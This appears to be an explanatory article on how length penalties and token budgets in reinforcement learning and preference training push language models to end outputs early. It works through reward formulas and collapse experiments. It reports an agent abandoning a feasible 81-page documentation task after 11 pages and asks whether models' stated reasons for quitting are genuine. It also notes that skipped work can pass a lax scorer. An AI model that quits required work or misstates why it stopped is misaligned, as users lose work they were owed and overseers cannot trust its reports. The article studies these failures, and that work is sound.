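# How length penalties and token budgets in training teach language models to stop early

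## How a language model stops, and how training changes when it does

Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until they stop. Each token takes computing time and costs money, so developers train models to be brief. They lower a model's score for long outputs, correct for length when the model learns from comparisons of answers, or set a cap or budget for the tokens it may write. A model that has learned to be brief might also quit a long task halfway. Whether the training causes this is a separate question from whether the reasons models give for quitting are the real ones, and the two questions have different amounts of evidence.

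*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, worked as an agent, acting through software tools over many steps to reconcile, review and publish 81 pages of documentation. It finished 11 and submitted a final answer. When the test software prompted it to confirm that it wanted to end the entire task, it submitted a final answer again without using a tool in between. It had used 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. The job was feasible, since a rule-based program had already completed it through the same tools. The researchers based the agent's allowance on the number of calls that program needed, plus a margin.

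### Stopping is a prediction

A language model writes in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. At each step, it uses the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, then adds one of them to the text. Its context window is the text it can draw on at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a maximum of one million tokens for the company's Claude models.

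A language model stops by producing an end token, a vocabulary entry that marks the end of the output and adds no text to it. Once the model produces this token, the software stops generating. *Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this by giving a padding token probability one at every position after the end token.

In an example from OpenAI's documentation for its gpt-oss models, the model responds to the question "What is 2 + 2?" with a line of reasoning and then the answer, "2 + 2 = 4." The answer takes eight tokens. The ninth, number 200002 in the vocabulary, signals that the model is done. OpenAI recommends ending training examples with the same token, and a model learns from such examples where answers end.

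A language model therefore stops by predicting an end token, just as it predicts any other token. The probability of the end token is close to zero in the middle of a sentence, high after the final full stop of a sufficient answer, and somewhere in between after the first of several promised paragraphs.

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026), a study of models that describe images, shows how directly length can depend on the end token's score. The researchers add a constant to that score at every step. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token, a positive constant leaves the caption's wording unchanged but ends it at the first point where the end token's raised score matches or beats every other token's. Training is less precise and usually changes the words too.

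A model can learn to stop too early or too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025; EOS stands for "end of sequence") reviews earlier findings, including those of Kulikov and colleagues (2021), who linked translations that ended too soon to treating the end token like any other token. Yue and colleagues (2024) found image-description models that kept writing after they had covered everything, partly because the end token's probability had become too low. Newman and colleagues (2020) trained a model on nested brackets without any end token, and it handled sequences up to ten times longer than those in its training data. The proposed explanation is that the end token leads a model to keep an implicit count and stop at familiar lengths. That experiment cannot establish whether large models do something similar, but if they do, the effect would show most on tasks much longer than the ones in training.

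### How an agent finishes

An agent produces many outputs for one task, so a message can end without the task ending. The harness, the software around the model, sends the task, runs any tool the model requests, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. A message often ends only because the agent is waiting for a tool, and gpt-oss has a separate stop token for that. The task ends when the model sends a designated final answer, calls a finish tool or, in some harnesses, sends a message with no tool call.

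These signals are also tokens. In SkillHorizon, each message is a structured object whose type is either "actions" or "final", and the word the model writes there determines whether it starts on the twelfth page or ends the job. The instructions also allowed the agent to end an incomplete task with "final", and asked it to state what remained unfinished and why it was ending.

Harnesses differ in how much they check before ending a run. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run several pieces of work at once, the main agent's first finish call ends the run, and the harness records missing submissions but does not block the ending. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, point out that a harness can be programmed to check whether the run should continue, but somebody has to write that logic for each task. Many frameworks instead rely on the model to signal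 that it has finished. In one of the paper's telecom episodes, the model called the finish tool when the customer's connection ran at 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200, and the run stopped.

A model can make a finish call too early because it misidentifies the stage the task has reached. When Wang and colleagues had models tag each message to a customer with the current stage, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at only 5.8 to 11.5% of checkpoints once work was under way. Among the five models whose weakest stage was the middle of the task, 82 to 90% of the well-formed wrong tags named a stage already past, an error that favors continuing, and the remaining 10 to 18% declared the task complete.

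Long jobs also give an agent more chances to stop early. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of stopping after each page before the last. It would finish an 81-page job about 45% of the time. With a 5% chance, it would finish that job less than 2% of the time, but would still finish a five-page job about 80% of the time. Real probabilities vary from page to page, but an increase that goes unnoticed on short tasks could keep an agent from finishing long ones.

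### How training moves the stopping point

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another model marks the better answer, and training raises its probability relative to the other. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, including the end token. The model therefore learns to end sooner if the preferred answers are mostly the shorter ones, and later if they are mostly the longer ones, whether or not length influenced the judges' choices.

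Reinforcement learning, in the form that matters here, has the model make several attempts at the same prompt. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and a program or another model gives it a score, the reward. Training then compares each rollout with its group by means of the advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Some versions also divide the result by the spread of the rewards. Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Usually every token in a rollout is given the same advantage, so the end token gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

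Suppose three rollouts all reach the right answer, under a reward that subtracts a little for length. The short one gets 0.9, the middle one 0.7 and the long one 0.5. Subtracting the average, 0.7, gives advantages of +0.2, 0 and −0.2. Training makes the short rollout more likely, including the end token at the point where it stopped. It makes the long rollout less likely, including the tokens that continued it where it might have stopped. Both changes push the model towards ending earlier.

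If the short rollout is wrong, its reward is −0.1 instead of 0.9. The average falls to about 0.37 and the advantages become −0.47, +0.33 and +0.13, so ending at that early point becomes less likely. The length deduction is the same in both cases, and the effect reverses only because the scorer marked the answer wrong. A short rollout that skipped part of the work but was still scored as correct would earn 0.9, and training would then make both skipping work and stopping early more likely.

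### What counts as an early stop

An early stop occurs when the model itself ends its work with required parts undone, even though it has enough tokens and tool calls left to do them and nothing else prevents it from continuing. Several other endings look similar from the outside.

| Ending | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early stop | The model ends with required work undone and room to do it | An agent publishes 11 of 81 pages and leaves 90% of its tool attempts unused |
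| Truncation | The system cuts the output off at a token limit | A developer requests an explanation of quantum physics with a limit of ten tokens |
| Concise complete answer | The model ends and nothing required is missing | "2 + 2 = 4." |
| Refusal | The model or a safety filter declines the task | A user asks for working malware and the model declines to write it |
| Justified question | The model needs something that only the user can supply | An agent has to move a meeting, finds two that fit the description and asks which one |
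| Honest failure | The model has tried, cannot do the rest and reports that | A coding agent reports that one test still fails after every repair it could find |

Automatic logs distinguish only some of these cases. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the labels that the company's API attaches to each output. There are separate labels for reaching the request's token limit, filling the context window, and a refusal by a safety classifier. When Claude ends its own turn, the output is labeled a natural completion. That label can cover a concise answer, a question to the user, an honest failure or an early stop, and someone has to compare the work with the task to tell them apart.

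Published definitions of premature termination are often broader than the one used here. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) counts any run whose last output fails the required end conditions, without checking whether the agent had room to continue or had met a real obstacle. Liu and colleagues measure unused tool attempts, but their count of incomplete goals combines blocked work with work the agent never attempted.

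The definition of stopping early also doesn't imply a cause. Anthropic documents a cause unrelated to length. If a developer's program inserts user text after every tool result, Claude may return an empty reply because it follows the pattern in the history and ends its turn. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of agents working under a token budget, one agent opened an input file and received a shortened extract with a warning that the output was capped. It ignored the warning and took a workload of millions of items to be 49. An agent that stopped after item 49 because of that mistake would have stopped early, even if nothing had pushed it towards brevity.

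### The causal claim

The suspicion about length training is a chain of four statements:

1. Training rewards brevity.
2. The model learns to stop sooner.
3. The habit carries over to long tasks, where it leaves required work undone.
4. The model explains the stop with a reason that is not the cause.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A developer can confirm that training rewards brevity by inspecting the reward or the preference data. To show that this makes the model stop sooner, researchers have to compare versions of it trained with and without the length pressure. To show that the effect carries over to long tasks, they have to repeat the comparison on long tasks and check what is missing at the end, since a shorter run may just be more efficient. To test an explanation of why the model stops sooner, they need independent evidence, such as what happens when they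 change only the suspected cause.

The 81-page run meets the definition of an early stop but provides none of these comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested a finished model, not its training, and their account of the run does not include the text of the agent's final answer. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed far more of a set of finance tasks in a different harness. The switch changed the tool interface and how context was handled, but not the requested reasoning effort, so training alone does not fully explain the model's unfinished work.

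## Length penalties in reinforcement learning

When the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, a model gets the same reward for a correct answer of 2,000 tokens as for one of 50, and its outputs often get longer during training. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) reported this growth in a reasoning model from Moonshot AI. Accuracy rose along with length, but long outputs took a lot of computation in training and in use, and people often didn't like them. The team therefore added a length penalty to the reward, as many other developers have done.

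### Why developers penalize length

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or working, before the final answer. The computation required grows faster than the chain's length, because the model uses all the earlier text to generate each new token. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, note that even a large company may run such a model at a loss, and that long outputs also slow responses and increase carbon emissions. When they asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, what 1 + 1 is, its answer took up more than a page.

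Much of the text in a chain of thought adds little. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split chains of thought into steps and measured the probability of the correct answer after each one. Most steps hardly changed it, and only 4% had a gain above 0.5 on the researchers' measure. Longer chains had a smaller share of useful steps. Removing only the useless steps would not reduce accuracy, but a length penalty applies to all tokens, whether or not they mattered. *Know When to Stop* (2026) criticizes length-based methods in general for also penalizing reasoning that is long because the problem is complex.

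### Penalties on correct answers

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a basic rule that subtracts a fixed amount per token from the score of a correct answer:

reward = 1 − γ × length, if the answer is correct

reward = 0, if the answer is wrong

If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.7. A correct answer of 12,000 tokens earns −0.2, which is less than a wrong answer earns, so this rule would favor wrong answers on problems that need long solutions.

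Arora and Zanette avoid this by comparing each correct rollout with the other correct rollouts for the same prompt:

reward = correct × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

z = (length − average length of the correct rollouts) ÷ standard deviation of those lengths

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The sigmoid function's output is always between 0 and 1, so a correct answer always earns more than 1 − α and a wrong one always earns 0. The penalty compares lengths only among answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't penalize a 10,000-token answer to a hard problem for being longer than a 300-token answer to an easy one.

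Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. Three are correct, with 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and one is wrong. With α at 0.4, the rewards and advantages are:

| Rollout | z | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | −1.22 | 0.91 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0 | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | +1.22 | 0.69 | +0.09 | +0.25 |
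| Wrong, any length | none | 0 | −0.60 | −0.75 |

The average reward is 0.60. (Arora and Zanette subtract the average reward of the other rollouts instead of the whole group's, which makes every advantage here a third larger without changing its sign.) Training makes all three correct rollouts more likely, especially the short one. The wrong rollout's length doesn't affect its score, so the model gains nothing by failing quickly.

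Without the wrong rollout, the advantages become +0.11, 0 and −0.11, and training makes the longest correct answer less likely, as in the earlier example with three correct rollouts. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example of the same problem, in which adding a length penalty to the reward lowers a correct response's advantage from 1 to −0.17. The developer may want this effect on easy prompts, but the same model also answers hard ones, and nothing in the formula prevents it from learning to end those answers early too.

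In Arora and Zanette's own experiments, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. They trained two models for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With α at 0.1, the seven-billion-parameter model went from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens on the MATH benchmark and lost one percentage point of accuracy. With α at 0.2, it went from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and lost two points. Compared with training without a penalty, an α of 0.2 cut token use by 77% on grade-school problems and only 22% on AIME, so the model did adjust to difficulty. Accuracy fell further with α at 0.4, and the researchers think this was probably because length dropped too quickly for the model to adapt.

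### Penalties on wrong answers too

Kimi Team's length reward also covers wrong answers. It starts from a number λ for each rollout:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

A correct rollout gets λ, and a wrong one gets the lower of λ and 0. A short wrong rollout therefore gets 0, while a wrong rollout that is the longest in its group gets −0.5. The team then multiplies this value by a weight and adds it to the correctness score.

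The shortest and longest lengths come from all the rollouts, including the wrong ones, so a short wrong rollout also affects the scores of the correct ones. If the wrong rollout in the example above has 1,000 tokens, the three correct ones get length scores of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5. Without the wrong rollout, they would get 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

Some reward rules give short wrong answers a bonus. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) adapts the reward of an earlier method, O1-Pruner, and scores each rollout by how far it falls below the group's average length, whether or not it is correct. A wrong answer of half the average length gets the full bonus. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) applies its length term only to correct answers, but it gives any response over the maximum length a score of −1, which is lower than an ordinary wrong answer gets. When a model is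 unlikely to solve a problem within the limit, stopping with a wrong answer is therefore safer than continuing.

### When every attempt fails

Penalizing wrong answers matters most on prompts where no rollout succeeds. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested a uniform penalty that makes this easy to see:

reward = correct − 0.3 × length ÷ maximum length

Suppose the maximum is 8,000 tokens and a model fails a prompt three times, after 800, 4,000 and 7,200 tokens. Without the length term, all three rewards are 0, so all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With the length term, the rewards are −0.03, −0.15 and −0.27, and the advantages are +0.12, 0 and −0.12. These rewards differ only because of length, so training reinforces the shortest failure and makes the model more likely to stop after 800 tokens.

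The reward doesn't reflect why that rollout was short. The model may have guessed, dropped a promising approach or written that the problem was too hard. Training also makes the 7,200-token rollout less likely, even though it may have been close to a solution. If this happens on many hard prompts, the length penalty can teach the model to give up early when a problem looks hard.

The effect is much stronger in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version of this training that divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The three failures then have advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Without a length penalty, the only correct rollout in a group of three would have an advantage of +1.41, so GRPO pushes the model towards the shortest failure almost as strongly as it would towards the only correct answer.

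A smaller penalty doesn't help. Reducing the weight from 0.3 to 0.01 shrinks the differences between the rewards by a factor of 30, but it shrinks their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages are still +1.22, 0 and −1.22. *LEAD* (2026) derives this cancellation for groups in which every rollout is correct, and the algebra is the same when every rollout is wrong. Arora and Zanette also noticed the cancellation. If the rewards of an all-correct group are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 whatever the penalty weight α is. They left division by the standard deviation out of their method. When they put it back as a test, length fell rapidly and accuracy fell sharply.

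Groups in which every rollout fails are more common on harder prompts. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a model solves a problem 20% of the time, all 16 rollouts fail in 2.8% of groups. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, they all fail in 44% of groups. The model therefore learns to fail quickly mainly on the hardest prompts, which are often the ones that need the most work.

Kimi Team's rule produces a milder version of this effect. When every response in a group fails, those in the shorter half of the length range all get 0 and the longer ones get less. The shorter failures still have a positive advantage, but the shortest gets no more than the others in that half. Under Arora and Zanette's reward, every failure gets 0, so a group of failures has no effect.

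### What happened in training

Several teams have seen training collapse under a length penalty, with outputs becoming very short and accuracy dropping steeply. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with Arora and Zanette's reward and α set to 0.2. At its best point, the model used 45% fewer tokens with no loss of average accuracy over five benchmarks. With more training, it used 90% fewer tokens, and average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 68.5%.

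Accuracy fell much more on hard problems than on easy ones. On grade-school problems, the collapsed model wrote 250 tokens instead of 2,370, and its accuracy went from 95.4% to 94.6%. On AIME 2024, it wrote about 2,000 tokens instead of 15,300, and its accuracy fell from 74.1% to 32.1%. A developer who checked only the easy benchmark would have seen much shorter answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

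Wrong answers always scored 0 in this experiment, so a reward for quick failure can't have caused the collapse. A more likely cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which keeps the push towards brevity at full strength in groups where every answer is correct. Dai and colleagues attribute the collapse to applying the penalty to prompts that the model hasn't yet learned to solve reliably. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

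Lee and colleagues argue that penalizing the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from the same family, under 11 reward configurations for 1,200 steps each. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, the uniform penalty cut token use by 90% and lowered accuracy from 88.8% to 68.0%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 30% to zero. A control trained only for correctness still scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used 26% fewer tokens than the original model, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the collapse.

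Their broader claim has weaker support. In another test, they varied only the weight on the length of wrong answers, and every weight above zero led to collapse, even 0.01. But the formula they print for these runs penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, the reverse of what their explanation describes. If they used that formula, training discouraged quick failure and the runs collapsed anyway. One of their two runs that applied the length penalty only to correct answers also collapsed, ending at 59.6%.

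When all rollouts fail and their lengths become similar, dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages bounded. With two rollouts, the advantage always has a size of 1, as the paper's own calculation shows, and with 16 it stays below 4. The paper's mathematical argument therefore also goes too far in claiming that the advantages grow without limit, though a difference of a few tokens can produce as large an advantage as a difference of thousands.

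The timing of the penalty also matters. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied a Kimi-style reward from the start of training on logic puzzles. Outputs quickly shrank until they contained almost nothing useful, and accuracy became unstable. Kimi Team had found that a penalty could slow early training, so it first trained without one. When Yuan and colleagues did the same on a set of mathematics problems, outputs fell from 3,072 to 1,678 tokens, while average accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 46.8%. Both experiments used the same rule for wrong answers, so that rule alone doesn't decide whether training collapses.

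They also tested Arora and Zanette's reward in the same mathematics setup, where it did much worse than in Arora and Zanette's own experiments. The table lists this result with the other losses.

| Experiment | Answers with a length penalty | Accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, five benchmarks | Correct only | 81.9% → 68.5% | −90% |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | All | 88.8% → 68.0% | −90% |
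| Lee and colleagues, the same model, collapsed run | Correct only | 88.8% → 59.6% | −89% |
| Yuan and colleagues, five benchmarks, against training without a penalty | Correct only | 47.2% → 35.5% | −50% |

These comparisons support the second claim in the causal chain, that a model trained to be brief stops sooner. They provide less evidence about whether the model gives up, because the researchers measured length and accuracy on problems with a single final answer, where a guess, a skipped check and an abandoned attempt all count as a short wrong answer.

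### Dividing by length has the opposite effect

The original form of GRPO also favors longer outputs when the answer is wrong, because it divides each rollout's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in it. If two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −0.6, each token's share of the penalty is −0.0012 in a rollout of 500 tokens but only −0.00012 in one of 5,000. For correct answers, the division favors short outputs, since a positive advantage has more effect per token when there are fewer tokens.

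*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and warned that it may make wrong answers progressively longer. Consistent with this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses. Some of the growth in length that developers penalize may therefore come from the training formula rather than from reasoning that the model needs.

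The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends it to developers who see outputs growing while accuracy stays flat. With Dr. GRPO, the weight of a length penalty also affects the size of the advantage again. In the example with three failures and a weight of 0.01, the advantage of the quickest failure falls from +1.22 to +0.004, which is still positive but tiny compared with the advantage of a correct answer.

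When every rollout fails under a length penalty, the shortest one has a positive advantage, and the original formula's division by length strengthens the push toward each of its tokens. In the example, an advantage of +1.22 is spread over 800 tokens and one of −1.22 over 7,200, so each token of the short failure gets nine times as strong a push as each token of the long one. When the advantage is negative, the same division punishes short wrong answers most heavily per token, as *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes.

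### The best length lies in between

Shorter outputs are sometimes as accurate as longer ones, or more accurate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) reports on three models trained with length penalties of different types and strengths and otherwise matched settings. In many of the comparisons, in both mathematics and programming, accuracy rose with average output length to a peak and then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, where training without a penalty did as well as the best penalized version or slightly better.

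To find out why long outputs did worse, the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most common one. As outputs grew longer, the most common answer was right more often, but individual answers also differed from it more often, and at some point that outweighed the gain. The models with the shortest outputs also gave scattered answers, but no correct answer had emerged as the most common. Models that stop before they have worked out an answer would produce this pattern, although the experiment doesn't show that this happened.

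A moderate penalty can improve a model, but a stronger one of the same kind can damage it. The best strength differed between models and between methods, so a developer can't copy a safe value from another paper. The developer also can't tell from a low average length whether the penalty is above or below the best strength for hard problems.

### Repairs, and what each leaves open

The most direct way to keep models from giving up is to remove length from the scores of wrong answers, as Arora and Zanette do. *ERR+* (2026) compares each rollout's length with the lengths of others in its group and withholds the length bonus from short wrong answers. Rules like these still reward correct answers for being shorter, and the collapses under penalties applied only to correct answers show that this can be enough to ruin a model.

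*DRPO* keeps a length penalty from giving long correct answers a negative advantage. It compares correct answers only with each other and weights the shorter ones more heavily, so the model still learns from every correct answer and isn't trained to avoid long solutions that work. But the method doesn't encourage the model to keep working on a problem it hasn't yet solved.

Another approach is to penalize length only where the model already succeeds. Dai and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by the share of correct rollouts and apply the penalty to the top 20%. Their model reached 83.4% average accuracy with 47% fewer tokens, and it stayed stable for 100 steps, whereas accuracy under the ordinary penalty began to fall after 40. Hard prompts no longer carry a length penalty, but the model could still learn brevity from the easy prompts and apply it to the hard ones. The researchers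 warn that training data that is too easy makes reasoning shrink rapidly.

A related method, the adaptive length penalty that Nohara and colleagues tested, weakens the penalty as a prompt gets harder:

reward = correct − β × length × max(share of rollouts that are correct, 1 ÷ number of rollouts)

β sets the overall strength. With 16 rollouts, the penalty on a prompt where all of them fail is one sixteenth of the penalty where all succeed. It never reaches zero, though, and wrong answers pay it too. If the training method also divides by the standard deviation, the discount for an all-wrong group cancels out, and the quickest failure again gets the full push.

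Yuan and colleagues penalize length only in correct rollouts, and only while batch accuracy is within a set distance of its best value so far. The penalty applies only to length beyond a margin (200 tokens in the logic experiment) above the shortest correct rollout. On logic puzzles, average accuracy was 93%, compared with 79% for training without a penalty, and final outputs averaged 535 tokens instead of 2,632. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 48.0% compared with 47.2%, with 45% fewer tokens. The method's weakness is that it judges other solutions against the shortest correct rollout. If that rollout was a lucky guess, careful solutions to the same problem lose reward for being longer.

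Other methods adjust the strength of the penalty during training. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) relaxes it when shortening becomes excessive, and reports over 50% fewer tokens at comparable accuracy. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues) also adapts the penalty, because a fixed one is hard to tune and doesn't adjust to the model's changing ability. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Light-R1 limits the reward for shortening so that length doesn't collapse early on.

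Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, penalizes only correct answers, measures length against a budget that follows recent correct answers, and lowers the penalty's weight by 5% when accuracy drops. On MATH-500 it used 62% fewer tokens, while accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%. Accuracy held steady or rose on the easier levels but fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale. A control based on average accuracy can miss this kind of loss. The result comes from a single run of one small model.

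Li and colleagues designed SWAP to concentrate the length penalty on useless steps. Its target length is the median length of the correct rollouts. If a correct rollout is longer, SWAP divides the penalty among its steps, giving a larger share to those that did little to raise the probability of the correct answer. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 53.4% with 64% fewer tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 64.2% to 66.8% with 51% fewer tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model. But checking a finished answer often does little to raise its probability, so SWAP can penalize a step that would have caught a mistake. It also needs a known answer to measure progress, and a task such as publishing 81 pages of documentation has no single correct answer.

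*Step-GRPO* (2026) penalizes a rollout only for being redundant compared with its group. It cut reasoning from about 9,000 to 4,000 tokens while accuracy stayed around 82%. A fixed token penalty in the same study lowered accuracy from about 82% to 74%.

LASER-DE, a variant from *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), is the only repair here that directly encourages a model to continue after failing. It promotes further exploration on incorrect responses, in the hope that the model will find a correct line of reasoning. As with dividing by length, the risk is that wrong answers get longer without getting closer to being right.

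*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that some complex reward designs may not suit the goal of efficient reasoning, and that simpler methods already balance accuracy and length well while using fewer training resources.

Almost all these fixes use correctness to decide when brevity is safe. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer against a known one. On a long task, however, a scorer may miss skipped work and mark an unfinished result correct. Even a penalty applied only to correct answers then favors that result because it is shorter.

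## Length control in preference training

Preference training usually relies on human or model judges rather than an answer key. These judges tend to choose the longer of two answers, so training made models wordier. Researchers responded by correcting for length, both in the training formula and in the evaluations that compare models. The right amount of correction removes the reward for padding, but too much rewards short answers, including those that are short because they are incomplete.

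### Why preference training made answers longer

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) analyzed MultiPref, a public collection of human judgments. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators chose the longer one 73% of the time. Longer answers are sometimes better, so not all of this preference is bias.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the benefit of preference training came from length. The researchers used a standard method in which a reward model is trained to predict judges' choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well with it. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and simulated judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 58% of the time. The researchers then replaced the reward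 model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. The judges still preferred the answers of the model trained with this formula to the original model's 56% of the time.

They also compared the reward scores of answers of similar length. Only 2% of the improvement in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions.

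The bias toward longer answers in the WebGPT labels was much smaller than its effect. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the labels only 55.7% of the time. But the reward model learned little from most pairs, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, has the same problem. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used a dialogue dataset in which preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. The DPO model's answers were about twice as long. DPO implicitly gives each answer a score. This score hardly depended on length for the dataset's answers, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variation for answers the trained models wrote.

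### A length term in the comparison

DPO compares the two answers by a margin:

margin = β × (gain of the preferred answer − gain of the rejected answer)

An answer's gain is how much training has raised its log-probability compared with the original model, and β is a constant such as 0.1. The pair's weight in the update is 1 − sigmoid(margin), which is 0.5 at the start, when both gains are zero. As the margin grows, this weight shrinks and the model learns less from the pair.

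Park and colleagues add a term for length:

margin = β × (difference in gains) + α × (length of the preferred answer − length of the rejected answer)

Suppose the preferred answer has 600 tokens and the rejected one has 300. Without the length term, the margin starts at 0 and the push is 0.5. With α at 0.005, the margin starts at 1.5 and the push falls to 0.18. The correction raises the long answer's margin because the formula treats longer answers as more likely to be preferred, so the model learns less from this choice. If the judges had preferred the 300-token answer, the margin would start at −1.5 and the push would be 0.82, about 4.5 times as strong as for the long answer.

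The effect on the model depends on how often each kind of pair occurs. Take 100 pairs with these lengths, and suppose the longer answer wins 73 of them, as in MultiPref. Adding up the pushes at the start of training gives:

| α | Starting margin when the longer answer wins | Total push towards longer answers | Total push towards shorter answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0 | 36.5 | 13.5 |
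| 0.0033 | 0.99 | about 20 | about 20 |
| 0.005 | 1.5 | 13 | 22 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.2 | 27 |

At an α of about 0.0033, the length penalty cancels out the preference for long answers. Below that value, training still favors long answers, and above it, training favors short ones even though the judges usually chose the long ones. Real pairs also differ in quality and length gap, so no single α balances the two across a real dataset.

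The term also grows with each token of difference in length, so an α that suits short texts can be far too strong for long ones. Park and colleagues used an α of 0.05 in some runs on summaries of about 40 tokens. At that α, a 10-token difference adds 0.5 to the margin, but the 300-token difference in the example would add 15.

In their experiments, the corrected models' answers were still slightly longer than those of the model before preference training, but much closer in length than ordinary DPO's. In one comparison on dialogue, the corrected model had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO with answers almost half as long, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favor longer answers.

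### Averaging over tokens

DPO is also sensitive to length, as *SteadyThought* (2026) describes, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. With β at 0.1, raising the log-probability of every token in the preferred answer by 0.01 increases the margin by 0.6 if the answer has 600 tokens, but by only 0.3 if it has 300.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average instead of the sum:

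score = β × log-probability of the answer ÷ its length

margin = score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer − γ

The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the rejected one. The researchers got good results with β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

In the example, suppose the tokens of the preferred 600-token answer have an average log-probability of −0.9 and those of the rejected 300-token answer −1.0. The sums are −540 and −300, so the preferred answer scores far lower only because it is longer. A method that compared these sums would have to inflate the probability of long text to put the preferred answer ahead. With averages and a β of 2, the scores are −1.8 and −2.0, and the preferred answer leads by 0.2. Subtracting a γ of 0.5 gives a margin of −0.3, so training keeps pushing towards a larger lead. If the lengths were swapped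 but the averages stayed the same, the margin would still be −0.3.

When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, the model produced long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on one benchmark fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. But the division didn't make answers especially short. After SimPO training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were 4% shorter, about as long as after DPO training, and Gemma-2-9B's were 17% longer.

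SimPO's formula doesn't reward an answer for having fewer tokens. Dividing by length gives each token of a short answer more weight, as in the original form of GRPO, but this strengthens the push away from short rejected answers as well as towards short preferred ones. *InSPO* (2025) recommends averaging over tokens in the same way for both answers so that training doesn't encourage shorter continuations. It also lets developers leave the end token out of the calculation, which removes the most direct push on the decision to stop.

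### Length-controlled win rates

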